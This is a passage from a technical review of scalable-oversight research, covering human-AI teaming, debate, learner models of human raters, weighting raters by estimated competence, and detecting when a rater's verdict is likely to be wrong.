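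A person who answers the questions they know and accepts a model's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model is right on 70% of questions, whether the person knows them or not. The person gets 30 right and the model gets 49 of the other 70, for a total of 79, which is 9 more than the model alone. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the total is 96.5, and the person adds only 1.5 points. The person would add nothing if the model correctly answered every question the person knows.

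The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy, because a hard question is likely to produce both a longer conversation and a wrong answer, whatever the person is trying to do. The pattern was also absent on a reading test where people with the model had done well too. But the reanalysis shows why a good team score is weak evidence that the person can judge the AI's reasoning. To test this ability, an experimenter would have to know which questions each person could answer beforehand.

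### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of AI oversight in 2018. It is meant to make the judge's task easier by having an opponent point out the flaws in each argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and describes mixed results. In experiments from 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In a 2023 experiment, debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better than when they heard from only one side.

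Carro and colleagues tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims in three short turns each. Every participant judged one claim, stated their confidence, read one debate and judged again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. In a comparison group, one copy of Claude argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

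Accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount after debate, but it started below the 50% expected from coin tosses. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after. Ninety-two coin tosses would produce 53 or more right answers about one time in eleven. So the debates helped people give up false beliefs, but the result is weaker evidence that people can reliably pick the true side after reading a debate.

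Another group read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic, which comes closer to measuring understanding because nobody had told them the answer. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, since people who answered the debated question scored almost the same. But the plausible range for the group's score runs from 49% to 67%, so there may have been no carryover. The researchers also asked the new question straight after the debate, when the arguments were still fresh.

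### What remains without the assistant

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether news items with pictures were real or fabricated, in sessions at the start of the study and two and four weeks later. They judged four items alone, discussed the same four with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items alone.

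People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot than before the discussion. At the start of a session, before any help, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, though this difference may have been due to chance. On the new items after the discussion, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, mainly because they accepted more fabricated items as real.

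No group did the same sessions without a chatbot, so the decline might come from boredom or tiredness rather than dependence. The partial recovery between sessions fits tiredness fairly well. The researchers had also removed beforehand the six items that the chatbot got wrong, so participants could do very well by agreeing with it and had little reason to learn to check its answers. Even so, the study gives no sign that a month of successful assisted judgements taught people to judge alone.

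An exploratory analysis of the conversations found a pattern resembling the assistance dilemma. Guiding questions from the chatbot correlated with better unaided accuracy on fabricated items at the start of sessions (0.46) but slightly worse accuracy during the discussion (−0.18). Giving away the answer immediately correlated with worse unaided accuracy (−0.31). These correlations may not reflect the chatbot's effect, because people who were already good at the task may have drawn different replies from it.

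Raters can also improve enough to make help unnecessary. When Jain and colleagues returned to their pool of crowd workers after several rounds of fact-checking, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing people the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help. The rise might be due to practice, to something people learned from the assistance, or to weaker raters leaving the pool. Whatever the cause, an assistant chosen for new raters could later make them less accurate, and their employer would find out only if it kept measuring their unaided accuracy.

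People may learn more from an assistant if they find out afterwards who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the experiments in the meta-analysis. Person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when people received both AI explanations and feedback on outcomes, but tended to do worse when they received explanations without feedback. The comparison is tentative because the experiments differed in other ways, but it suggests that showing Ana the assistant's reasoning may not help her much if she never learns when it was wrong.

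### Feedback, skill and confidence in novice counsellors

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether feedback on counselling practice builds skill or only confidence. The 94 participants were novices who had studied a related subject but had less than a year's experience. Each had a ten-minute text conversation with a client simulated by a language model, practised with a second simulated client for 20 minutes, and finished with a third for ten minutes. During the practice, a randomly chosen half could read AI feedback on their replies, including suggested alternatives. Software then scored how often the novices used particular skills well in the first and last conversations.

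The novices who practiced without feedback got worse at showing empathy. The share of their replies that showed it well fell by 9.6 percentage points, while in the feedback group it rose by 5.4 points. This 15-point difference is strong evidence that feedback helped. The feedback group also improved at asking questions and reflecting back what the client had said, but its gains were not significantly larger than the other group's. Both groups gave fewer unsuitable suggestions.

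The novices who practised alone became significantly more confident in their listening skills, by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7, even as their empathy declined. The feedback group's confidence rose by 0.13 points, which could be chance. An employer who asked the novices how much they had learned might have concluded that practice without feedback worked better.

Louie and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the decline. The simulated clients resisted suggestions, so novices learned to make fewer, but the clients didn't react differently to empathetic replies, so novices had no reason to keep giving them. Ana may learn just as selectively from her work. If programmers complain whenever she rejects a sound change but nobody tells her when she approves a flawed one, she will probably learn to approve more.

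The trial measured skill only minutes after practice, and it had no group without AI. The scoring software and the feedback model were also trained on the same expert comments, so some of the benefit may have come from novices copying a style that the software scored highly. The trial's design is its most useful part for oversight, because the novices worked without feedback both before and after the practice.

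### Data that a learner model would need

An item response model can give each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study in which Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann did this. The model with two separate abilities predicted the results better than a model with only one. People who were good at working out what others think did better when working with AI, but not when working alone.

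For oversight, the ability to work with AI would need to be divided further, because Ben scores as high as Ana with the assistant even though he contributes nothing when it is wrong. An experiment would have to record more than most of those above did to tell such people apart.

| Measurement to add | What the learner model could then separate |
|---|---|
| A verdict before the help appears | What the overseer knew from what the assistant supplied |
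| Whether the advice was right, and whether the overseer opened it | Checking advice from copying it |
| The skills that each item requires | A gap in one skill from a general habit of trusting the assistant |
| Help given or withheld at random | The effect of help from the difficulty of the items where people want it |
| New items without help, weeks later | Lasting understanding from temporary support |
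| A group that never has the assistant | The effects of help from those of practice or tiredness |

Asking raters for a verdict before they see the AI's help may itself change the result. Jain and colleagues cite research in which doing so reduced overreliance on AI advice. That would be useful at work, but an experiment that asks for early verdicts may therefore underestimate how much people copy advice when they see it first. Raters may also put little thought into a verdict they know they can revise. Withholding help altogether on a random share of items would guard against this.

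Cases where the assistant gives wrong advice are likely to be the scarcest data. Estimating how often Ana misses flaws after bad advice takes 62 such cases for a single skill. If her assistant is wrong on one flawed change in five, she would have to judge about 310 flawed changes with its help to see that many. An employer could plant bad advice as it plants flaws, but raters who discovered this might start ignoring good advice too.

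The larger experiment by Recchia and colleagues came fairly close to collecting suitable data. Each person stated a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it and after researching the question, on 48 questions where it was known whether the person and the AI were correct. The questions were labelled by subject but not by specific skill, and nobody answered another set without the AI at the end. Twelve such questions would have taken each person about four hours and given a first estimate of whether weeks of checking an AI had made them any better at it.

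## Weighting and selecting raters by estimated competence

An employer that has estimated what its raters can judge can use the estimates to choose whom to ask and, when raters disagree, to give more weight to those who are usually right. The calculations are simple if the estimates are good. However, most published methods estimate accuracy from how often raters agree with one another, without checking any verdicts against known answers.

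### Votes that count for more

Suppose Ana rejects a code change, while Ben and a third reviewer, Cara, approve it. On changes of this kind, Ana is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time, whether the change is flawed or sound. Half of such changes are flawed, and the three reviewers err independently.

If the change is flawed, Ana is right and the others are wrong, and the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is sound, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The first figure is four times the second, so there is an 80% chance that the change is flawed, although a majority vote would have approved it.

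Taking logarithms turns this calculation into a weighted vote. A rater with accuracy p has the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds that the change is flawed equal the total weight of the raters who rejected it minus the total weight of those who approved it. Ana's weight is 2.20 and Ben and Cara have 0.41 each, so the log-odds are 1.39, or odds of four to one. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. If the employer used plain accuracy as the weight, Ben and Cara would together have 1.2 against Ana's 0.9, and she could never outvote them both.

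Now suppose that judging the change depends on knowing database security, where Ana follows her false rule about quotation marks and is right only 30% of the time. The two probabilities become 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.048 and 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, so the same votes give a 16% chance of a flaw. Ana's weight is now −0.85, so her rejection is evidence that the change is sound.

If one change in ten depends on security, Ana's overall accuracy is 84%, and an employer using only that figure would put the chance of a flaw at 70% instead of 16%. The employer therefore needs a separate weight for each skill. Liu and colleagues make the same criticism of preference models that give each rater one reliability number, since a rater may judge some kinds of prompt well and others badly.

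How common flaws are and how much evidence the employer has also matter. If only one change in twenty is flawed, the first set of votes gives a 17% chance of a flaw instead of 80%. If Ana got all ten marked items right, her estimated accuracy is 1 and her weight is infinite, so no number of colleagues could outvote her. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one lowers her weight to 2.40.

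Some raters are much better at judging flawed changes than sound ones, or the reverse. In the earlier example of severity, Ana rejected 60% of flawed changes and 10% of sound ones, while Ben rejected 90% and 60%. A rejection from Ana multiplies the odds of a flaw by 6, and one from Ben by only 1.5. But an approval from Ben divides the odds by 4, and one from Ana by only 2.25. If the employer estimates both rejection rates for each rater, it can give Ben's approvals substantial weight and mostly discount his rejections, without a separate correction for severity.

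### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which applied it to crowd workers' labels of how bored or engaged people looked in video clips, describes the steps:

1. Estimate the most likely answer for each item from everyone's labels.
2. Treat these answers as correct and work out how often each rater errs.
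3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule is met.

Step 3 is the weighted vote described above, with a full confusion matrix for each rater.

It may seem odd that agreement can reveal accuracy, but three raters are enough to show how it works. Ana and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. Ana and Cara also agree 58% of the time, while Ben and Cara agree 52% of the time. Let c be twice a pair's agreement rate minus 1, so the three pairs have values of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If raters err independently and are equally accurate on flawed and sound changes, then

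(2 × Ana's accuracy − 1)² = c(Ana, Ben) × c(Ana, Cara) / c(Ben, Cara)

The right side is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so Ana's accuracy is 0.9. This makes her the best reviewer, and the employer found this out without grading any verdicts.

It would need a lot of data, though. After 100 shared items, chance alone typically moves an agreement rate by about five percentage points, enough to hide the difference between 52% and 50%. Taking the negative square root also gives a second solution, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which would produce exactly the same agreement. To choose between the solutions, the employer has to assume that its raters are mostly better than chance.

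Estimating a separate error rate for each category can make a large difference. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators, five expert and seven mediocre, with three labels for each of 1,500 items. Majority voting and a simple reliability-weighted vote both recovered 85.4% of the true labels, and Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates these separate rates, recovered 88.7%. The weighted vote did no better than majority voting because no annotator was worse than chance. In another simulation, where annotators' errors depended on the true category, the two voting methods both recovered 79.4% and Dawid and Skene's recovered 88.1%. Its lead was larger there because the voting methods cannot estimate error rates by category.

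### When raters share an error

The simulated annotators made their errors independently. The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model. The assumption is probably false for raters with similar training.

Suppose Ben and Cara learned security from the same course and now give the same verdict on every change, still with 60% accuracy. Each agrees with Ana as often as before. From these agreement rates, the formula estimates Ana's accuracy at 58% and Ben's and Cara's at 100%. The employer would then let the two weaker reviewers overrule the best one every time. A majority vote would reach the same verdicts, but the formula is worse because its estimates also make those verdicts look certain.

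Errors can be correlated even between raters who have nothing in common, because some items are harder than others. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) analyzed the ratings of five dentists who had all checked the same thousands of dental X-rays for early decay. They fitted several models, used each one to simulate new ratings, and checked whether the simulated vote counts resembled the real ones. Dawid and Skene's model failed this test. The models that passed combined Dawid and Skene's separate accuracies for positive and negative cases with a difficulty for each item, as in an item response model.

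Adding item difficulty to the model accounts for items that everyone finds hard, but not for a flaw that nearly everyone confidently misses, because the votes on it look like votes on an easy, sound change. To detect such flaws, the employer needs outside evidence, such as gold questions (items with known answers) that contain that kind of flaw.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that Dawid and Skene's model also assumes annotators behave the same way throughout. Reviewers who learn, forget or get tired violate this assumption. *Knowledge Learning with Crowdsourcing* (2022) suggests tracking workers' reliability with hidden Markov models, in which a person moves between unobserved states over time. Bayesian knowledge tracing is also a hidden Markov model.

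### Reliability estimates in language-model training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) incorporates Dawid and Skene's method into language model training. The result, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, works with methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

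The method first estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator over three labels: first answer better, second answer better, or tie. It uses these matrices to infer the most likely true label of each pair and drops the pairs it labels as ties. It then weights each remaining pair in training by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. With five equally reliable annotators, a five-to-none vote has a consistency score of 1, and a three-to-two vote has a score of about 0.03. The final weight ranges from 0.5 for an even split to nearly 1, so contested pairs still have some influence.

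Huang and colleagues tried this with two small language models, three training methods and two datasets. They measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. For a Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators), the win rate on a set of hard prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gain on MultiPref was for a Qwen model trained with SimPO, which rose from 69.1% to 85.4% on a different benchmark. The new method raised the win rate in 32 of 36 tests, and 15 of these gains were statistically significant. Ten of the 15 involved SimPO, which did very badly on one of the datasets without the new method.

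These gains may depend less on information about the annotators than the method's name suggests. On MultiPref, the method labelled 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting, so it discarded many more contested pairs. Simply dropping the pairs on which annotators said they were least confident achieved about half of the full improvement on the hard prompts, raising the Llama model's win rate to 45.2%, though it slightly lowered one of the other scores.

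The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all the ratings listed first as one person's work, all those listed second as another's, and so on for six positions. They found systematic differences between the positions, and the win rates mostly rose here too. But because the reliability scores were for list positions rather than identified people, the gain is not evidence that the method had learned what any individual could judge.

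The individual estimates on MultiPref also need careful interpretation. Most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and Huang and colleagues traced the lowest scores mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs, so an employer that dismissed everyone with a low score would mostly dismiss newcomers. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) explains that a full confusion matrix for L labels has L(L − 1) free parameters. With three labels, that is six per annotator, too many to estimate from a handful of judgements.

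A related method, *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025), estimates reliability during training. It alternates between inferring how likely each label is to be correct and updating the language model with those probabilities as weights. The estimates therefore depend partly on the model being trained, which could be a problem if the model already shares the annotators' mistakes.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further and allow negative weights. They multiply the difference in quality in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model by a trust value α for each rater:

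P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r(A) − r(B))))

A positive α means the rater usually prefers the better option, zero means the choices are random, and a negative α means the rater usually prefers the worse option. Training estimates α together with the reward model, and raters don't have to judge the same pairs. In simulations where most raters were reliable, the method got the direction right about 99% of the time. It also outperformed competing methods on four simulated control tasks.

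Reversing every reward and every α leaves all the predictions unchanged, as with the two solutions for Ana, Ben and Cara, so the method needs a reliable majority to choose the correct signs. If most of a team wrongly approved unsafe database queries, the one reviewer who consistently rejected them would get a negative α, and the system would treat that reviewer's warnings as recommendations.

### Allowing for what a rater could not check

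All these methods treat reliability as a property of the person. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* models annotators' knowledge and judgement inside the preference model, to account for how well their feedback is likely to match what they really want.

As an invented example, suppose raters value factual accuracy at 2 units, so they would choose an accurate answer over an otherwise equal inaccurate one 88% of the time if they could tell which was which. If they can tell in only a quarter of cases and guess in the rest, they choose the accurate answer about 60% of the time. Fitting the standard model to these choices would give accuracy a value of only about 0.4 units. Length and friendliness would get their full value, because raters can always see which answer is longer or friendlier. A language model trained on these estimates would learn to put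 friendliness well ahead of accuracy.

The workshop paper reports that its adjustment produced preference models that gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did. The adjustment needs an estimate of how likely a rater is to judge correctly, which a learner model might supply. An error in that estimate would carry over into the values the developer infers, as in Lang and Forré's method for correcting feedback.

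### Choosing whom to ask

Weighting raters can't add knowledge that none of them has, and combining many weak verdicts is expensive. If raters err independently, about 40 people who are each 60% accurate must vote to match the accuracy of one person who is right 90% of the time. An employer could therefore pay the more accurate rater many times as much as each of the others and still save money.

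*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice as a planning problem. At each step, a program either acts on its current estimate of what people want or pays to ask one of several teachers. The teachers differ in price and in rationality, which works like the trust value α but is never negative. In one example, a program recommends academic conferences by asking three professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. The first professor answers at random. The second would choose the most relevant kind over the least relevant only 52% of the time, and the third almost always would.

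The program plans several steps ahead, accounting for how much an answer would improve its later choices. It outperformed programs that asked all their questions in a fixed initial period, as well as a version that did not choose between teachers. The earlier method in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) plans only one question ahead and picks the teacher who seems most informative at that moment.

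The most accurate rater is not always the most informative. A rater who always prefers the better of two answers reveals which is better but not by how much. A less consistent rater chooses the better answer more often when the gap in quality is larger, so the frequency of this rater's mistakes indicates the size of the gap. That could help a developer fit a reward model. For Ana's employer, which only wants to know whether to approve a change, the accurate reviewer is better.

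The employer also has to know which changes raise security questions before anyone has reviewed them, so that it can send those changes to whoever is best at security. It can search for known signs, such as code that builds database queries, but it would have no way to choose the right reviewer for a kind of flaw that nobody has listed.

### Specialists who can only rule things out

Sometimes no single person can judge the whole task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers multiple-choice questions in which each option falls within a different specialist's field. A heart specialist may not know what disease a patient has, but can say that it isn't heart disease. For each question, the employer picks an option at random and asks the specialist in that field whether it is the answer, and the specialist usually rules it out.

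These negative answers are enough to estimate an AI system's accuracy. Say there are K options and the system has chosen a wrong one. The option that the specialist rules out is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, so it exposes the system's mistake with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of questions on which the specialist did not rule out the system's answer, then

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

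With four options and q = 0.9, the system's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

This method requires more judgements. To match the precision of 100 fully correct answers, the employer would need 100 × (1 + (K − 2)/accuracy) negative ones, or about 386 in this example. With 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time, it would need 7,100. Yin and colleagues had this problem when they tested an AI system on identifying a company's industry from its financial report. Their estimate of its accuracy from negative answers alone was 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, compared with 19% from full answers. On medical abstracts, with fewer options and many more examples, the two estimates were 69% and 70%.

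In these tests, Yin and colleagues generated the negative answers from the benchmarks' known answers instead of asking specialists. The results therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't show how often a real specialist would wrongly rule out the right option.

They suggest that engineers could find the source of a software fault this way, if each confirmed that it did not come from their own component. The method fits Ana's work less well, because a code change can contain several flaws or none. "No flaw" would have to be one of the options, and no specialist is responsible for it.

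### A learning model that selects crowd workers

The nearest direct test of tutoring methods on raters is *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues. They asked whether a model of learning could identify who would do best after training, rather than who was best at the start.

In the first experiment, 27 volunteers answered yes-or-no questions about images. They began with elephants, clownfish and planes, which gave the researchers a record of past work. The new task was to recognise petunias. Each volunteer answered 30 training questions in batches of ten, seeing the correct answers after each batch, and 30 working questions without seeing the correct answers. The second experiment had 35 volunteers and used Lenten roses as the new task.

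The selection program kept the better half of the volunteers after each round. It judged them partly on their past work, using estimated correlations between tasks, and partly on a modified Rasch model in which ability grows with practice:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α ln(N + 1) − β)))

Here N is the number of training questions so far, α is how fast the person learns, and β is the difficulty of the task. A slow starter with a high α could therefore stay in. The program finally chose seven volunteers in the first experiment and nine in the second. Their accuracy on the working questions was:

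| Selection method | Petunias (7 chosen from 27) | Lenten roses (9 chosen from 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Best scores on equal numbers of training questions | 0.764 | 0.956 |
| Keep the better half each round | 0.771 | 0.944 |
| Regression on past work | 0.771 | 0.936 |
| Better half, with past work | 0.781 | 0.950 |
| Better half, with past work and the learning model | 0.798 | 0.961 |
| Best possible choice | 0.914 | 1.000 |

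The full method did best in both experiments, but only slightly. Compared with the best of the three other methods, it closed about a fifth of the gap to the best possible choice in the first experiment and about a tenth in the second. Seven people answering 30 questions each give at most 210 answers, so the lead of 0.027 in the first experiment amounts to fewer than six right answers, and the lead of 0.005 in the second amounts to one or two. Chance would typically move an accuracy based on 210 answers by about 0.03, so these samples are too small to show whether the learning model helps with selection.

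After ten training questions, volunteers' average accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.79 in the first experiment and from 0.65 to 0.85 in the second. Each figure is based on about 300 answers, so luck can't plausibly explain rises this large. No group practised without seeing the answers, so some of the rise may come from familiarity with the task. Sun and colleagues calculate that training is worthwhile if a volunteer answers at least about 23 working questions on petunias, or 33 on Lenten roses, for every ten training questions.

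Training all the raters seems to have helped much more than selecting the best ones. In the petunia experiment, the seven selected volunteers scored 0.798, hardly better than the whole group's average of 0.79 after one round of training, though the two figures may come from batches of different difficulty. An employer with a limited number of known-answer items might do better to use them to train raters than to rank them, at least when the skill is easy to learn.

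Sun and colleagues also simulated pools of 40 to 160 workers. Their method's average advantage was larger in these simulations, but the simulated workers learned according to the same model that the method used. The selection methods performed more similarly as the number of training questions grew. So if information about past work is useful, it is probably most useful when marked items are scarce, as they would be for Ana. The past work would also have to be similar. Accuracy on Lenten roses had an estimated correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on marigolds, but 0.10 with accuracy on red foxes.

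Recognising a flower takes seconds, and anyone can see the evidence. Reviewing code or auditing an AI agent takes far more knowledge, and ten examples are unlikely to raise anyone's accuracy at these tasks by 20 points.

### Predicting which mistake a person will make

Sun and colleagues' model predicts only whether an answer will be right. *Visual Knowledge Tracing* (Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha, 2022) tried to predict which answer a learner would give for a particular image. The study recruited 150 crowd workers for each of three tasks: telling apart five species of butterfly, three conditions of the retina, and three kinds of invented object. Each worker saw 30 images, with the correct answer shown after each one, then 15 more without the answers.

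One neural network turned each image into a list of visual features. A second tracked a person's answers to estimate how that person was currently using those features to classify images. Because this estimate was based on features, the second network could predict the person's answers even for images that nobody in the study had yet seen. For example, a learner who judged butterflies by colour would tend to confuse species of similar colour.

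On the butterflies and retinas, where people learned more, tracing individuals predicted their answers better than a fixed model that treated everyone alike, by about 8% and 6% on a measure of precision. On the invented objects, the hardest task and the one where people learned least, the fixed model was about 3% better.

Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that such models could detect poor annotators early and find those with specialist knowledge, though they did not test this. Applying their models to oversight is also difficult because the models received the correct label of each image along with the image, and their predictions became much worse without the label. An employer could use such a model to predict Ana's verdicts on known-answer items, but has no correct label to give it for most of her work.

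### Dissent that is not an error

Almost every method in this section may suppress legitimate differences of value, because it gives less weight to raters who disagree with the majority. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer brief answers and 30 prefer detailed ones. Dawid and Skene's method would score the 30 as nearly always wrong, which would give the majority more influence than it has in an ordinary vote. With negative trust values, the minority's preference for detail would even count as evidence for brevity.

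Several of the researchers acknowledge the problem. Huang and colleagues say their "latent true preference" is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but the language model still trains on it as the preferred answer. Their method does drop many contested pairs, so the model gets no training on some questions where people differ. Freedman and colleagues assume that all their teachers want the same thing, and leave conflicts of value to social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

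Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a company should first find out whether a response expresses a preference at all. They distinguish four kinds of response and recommend treating each differently.

| Kind of response | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | The rater answers the same question differently on another day. | Leave it out or give it little weight. |
| An opinion made up on the spot | The answer changes with the wording, as when "90% survive" becomes "10% die". | Ask in a better way and interpret the answer cautiously. |
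| A different reading of the question | The rater is consistent but takes a word such as "helpful" to mean something else. | Fix the question or screen the raters. |
| A genuine preference | The answer is stable over time and across wordings, and fits the rater's other views. | Keep it, and represent disagreements instead of averaging them. |

On this view, a rater's answers should get less weight if they are inconsistent, but not because they are in the minority. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* describes a similar approach in research on subjective labelling. Researchers keep individual viewpoints and check whether people agree with their own earlier answers to distinguish valid interpretations from noise.

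However, consistency can't separate values from errors, so Ana's false rule about quotation marks would pass as a genuine preference. Her employer can test this more directly by showing her that a query lets an attacker insert commands. If she changes her verdict, she had made an error. If she still approves because only three colleagues will use the tool, she and her employer disagree about acceptable risk.

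The employer could also ask separately whether an attacker could insert commands and whether the risk is acceptable here. It can weight answers to the first question by estimated competence. The second is for whoever has the authority to decide, and a reviewer's record of finding security holes is no reason to give that reviewer's tolerance for risk more weight. Liu and colleagues raise the same issue for preference data in general, where developers have to choose between estimating an average preference, the preferences of particular groups or those of each person. For a judgement such as whether an answer is politically neutral, people may not even agree on which part of the question is factual, and then it is unclear what weighting by accuracy would mean.

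## Detecting when a particular judgement is likely to be wrong

Suppose Ana's employer knows that she is right about nine changes in ten. She judges about 200 changes a week, so about 20 of her judgements are wrong, but her average doesn't show which ones. If the employer could identify even some of these, it could send those changes to a second reviewer before anyone ran the code.

### A chance of error for each verdict

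Bayesian knowledge tracing gives the probability that Ana's next answer is right, and her chance of error is 1 minus that. Pardos and Heffernan's *KT-IDEM* accounts for difficulty by giving each item its own guess and slip rates. Say there is an 80% chance that Ana knows how to spot unsafe database queries. If the code builds the query in one line, her slip rate might be 0.05 and her guess rate 0.6, so her chance of missing the flaw is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 12%. If the pieces come from several files, both rates might be 0.3, and her chance of missing it rises to 38%.

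The extra rates helped only where there was enough data for each item. On ten sets of exercises from ASSISTments, the online maths tutor, they raised the average AUC from 0.67 to 0.70. Each item was a template that generates many similar questions, so hundreds of pupils had answered it. On 12 skills from a cognitive tutor, the extra rates raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.71 for the five skills with more than six answers per problem, but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.60 for the other seven. An ordinary code change may get only one verdict, so Ana's employer would have to group changes by type, much as the templates group questions.

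On ordinary work the employer also doesn't know whether a change is flawed, and the chance that Ana is wrong then depends on whether she approved or rejected the change. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a security hole, and she misses 20% of the holes and rejects 10% of the sound changes. She approves 830 changes, of which 20 are flawed, and rejects 170, of which 90 are sound. So 2.4% of her approvals are wrong, compared with 53% of her rejections.

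If the employer rechecked the verdicts most likely to be wrong, it would recheck all her rejections and leave every hole she missed in place. It should multiply each verdict's chance of error by the harm the error would do. In this example, rechecking an approval prevents more harm on average than rechecking a rejection if a missed hole does more than about 22 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

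### Carelessness and gaming the system

Tutoring programs record how pupils answer as well as what they answer, and researchers have used these records to look for careless mistakes, or slips. *More Accurate Student Modeling through Contextual Estimation of Slip and Guess Probabilities* (Baker, Corbett and Aleven, 2008) introduced a method that uses a pupil's later answers to estimate whether a mistake was a slip. If the pupil probably had the skill and gets the next two questions on it right, the mistake was probably a slip. Suppose the model gave Ana a 70% chance of having a skill when she made a mistake. With her usual guess and slip rates, and assuming she learned nothing along the way, two right answers afterwards would put the chance of a slip at 88%, and two wrong ones would put it at 9%.

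This method needs later answers, so researchers also train programs to predict its results from behaviour at the time. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis*, did this with records from 181 pupils playing a game about decimals. They used 17 features, such as how long the pupil took and whether the previous answer was right. The predictions typically differed from the original method's results by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.37 for predicting the average every time. But nobody had confirmed that the pupils were careless, so the 0.20 measures only how closely one model's output matches another's.

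The same study included a second detector, which uses the pupil's estimated knowledge and the 17 features to predict whether an answer will be correct, then treats the part of the prediction that comes from behaviour as a measure of carelessness. The two detectors' results were negatively correlated (−0.21), although they should have agreed. Pupils who were more careless according to the first detector did better on a later test than others with the same estimated knowledge, while those who were more careless according to the second did worse. Zhang and colleagues think the first detector finds mistakes by pupils who have the skill, while the second finds hurried behaviour whether or not the pupil has the skill.

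The two detectors would therefore lead an employer to different conclusions about whether Ana needs training or a rest. The cause of an error matters less when choosing which verdicts to recheck, and for that purpose the first step of the second detector is closer to what the employer needs. This step also shows why a simple rule such as "recheck quick verdicts" is risky. With the other features accounted for, spending longer on a question lowered the predicted chance of a right answer, but being slower than other pupils on questions about the same skill raised it.

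Pupils game the system when they exploit a tutoring program to get through exercises instead of learning. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) describes pupils who guess at random, try one answer after another, or request hints until the program reveals the solution. A reviewer who copies the assistant's verdict does something similar.

Researchers usually train a program to recognise gaming from examples that people have labelled. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), two researchers labelled stretches of eight actions. They agreed well (kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect) and found gaming in 39 of 117 stretches. The researchers had studied the records closely, and an automatic detector would probably do worse.

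Simpler rules use time alone. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) counted a hint request as too quick if it came within 17 seconds. The researchers chose 17 seconds because a quarter of the students' requests came sooner. An employer that set its cut-off this way would flag a quarter of its reviewers' requests for help even if every reviewer was working carefully.

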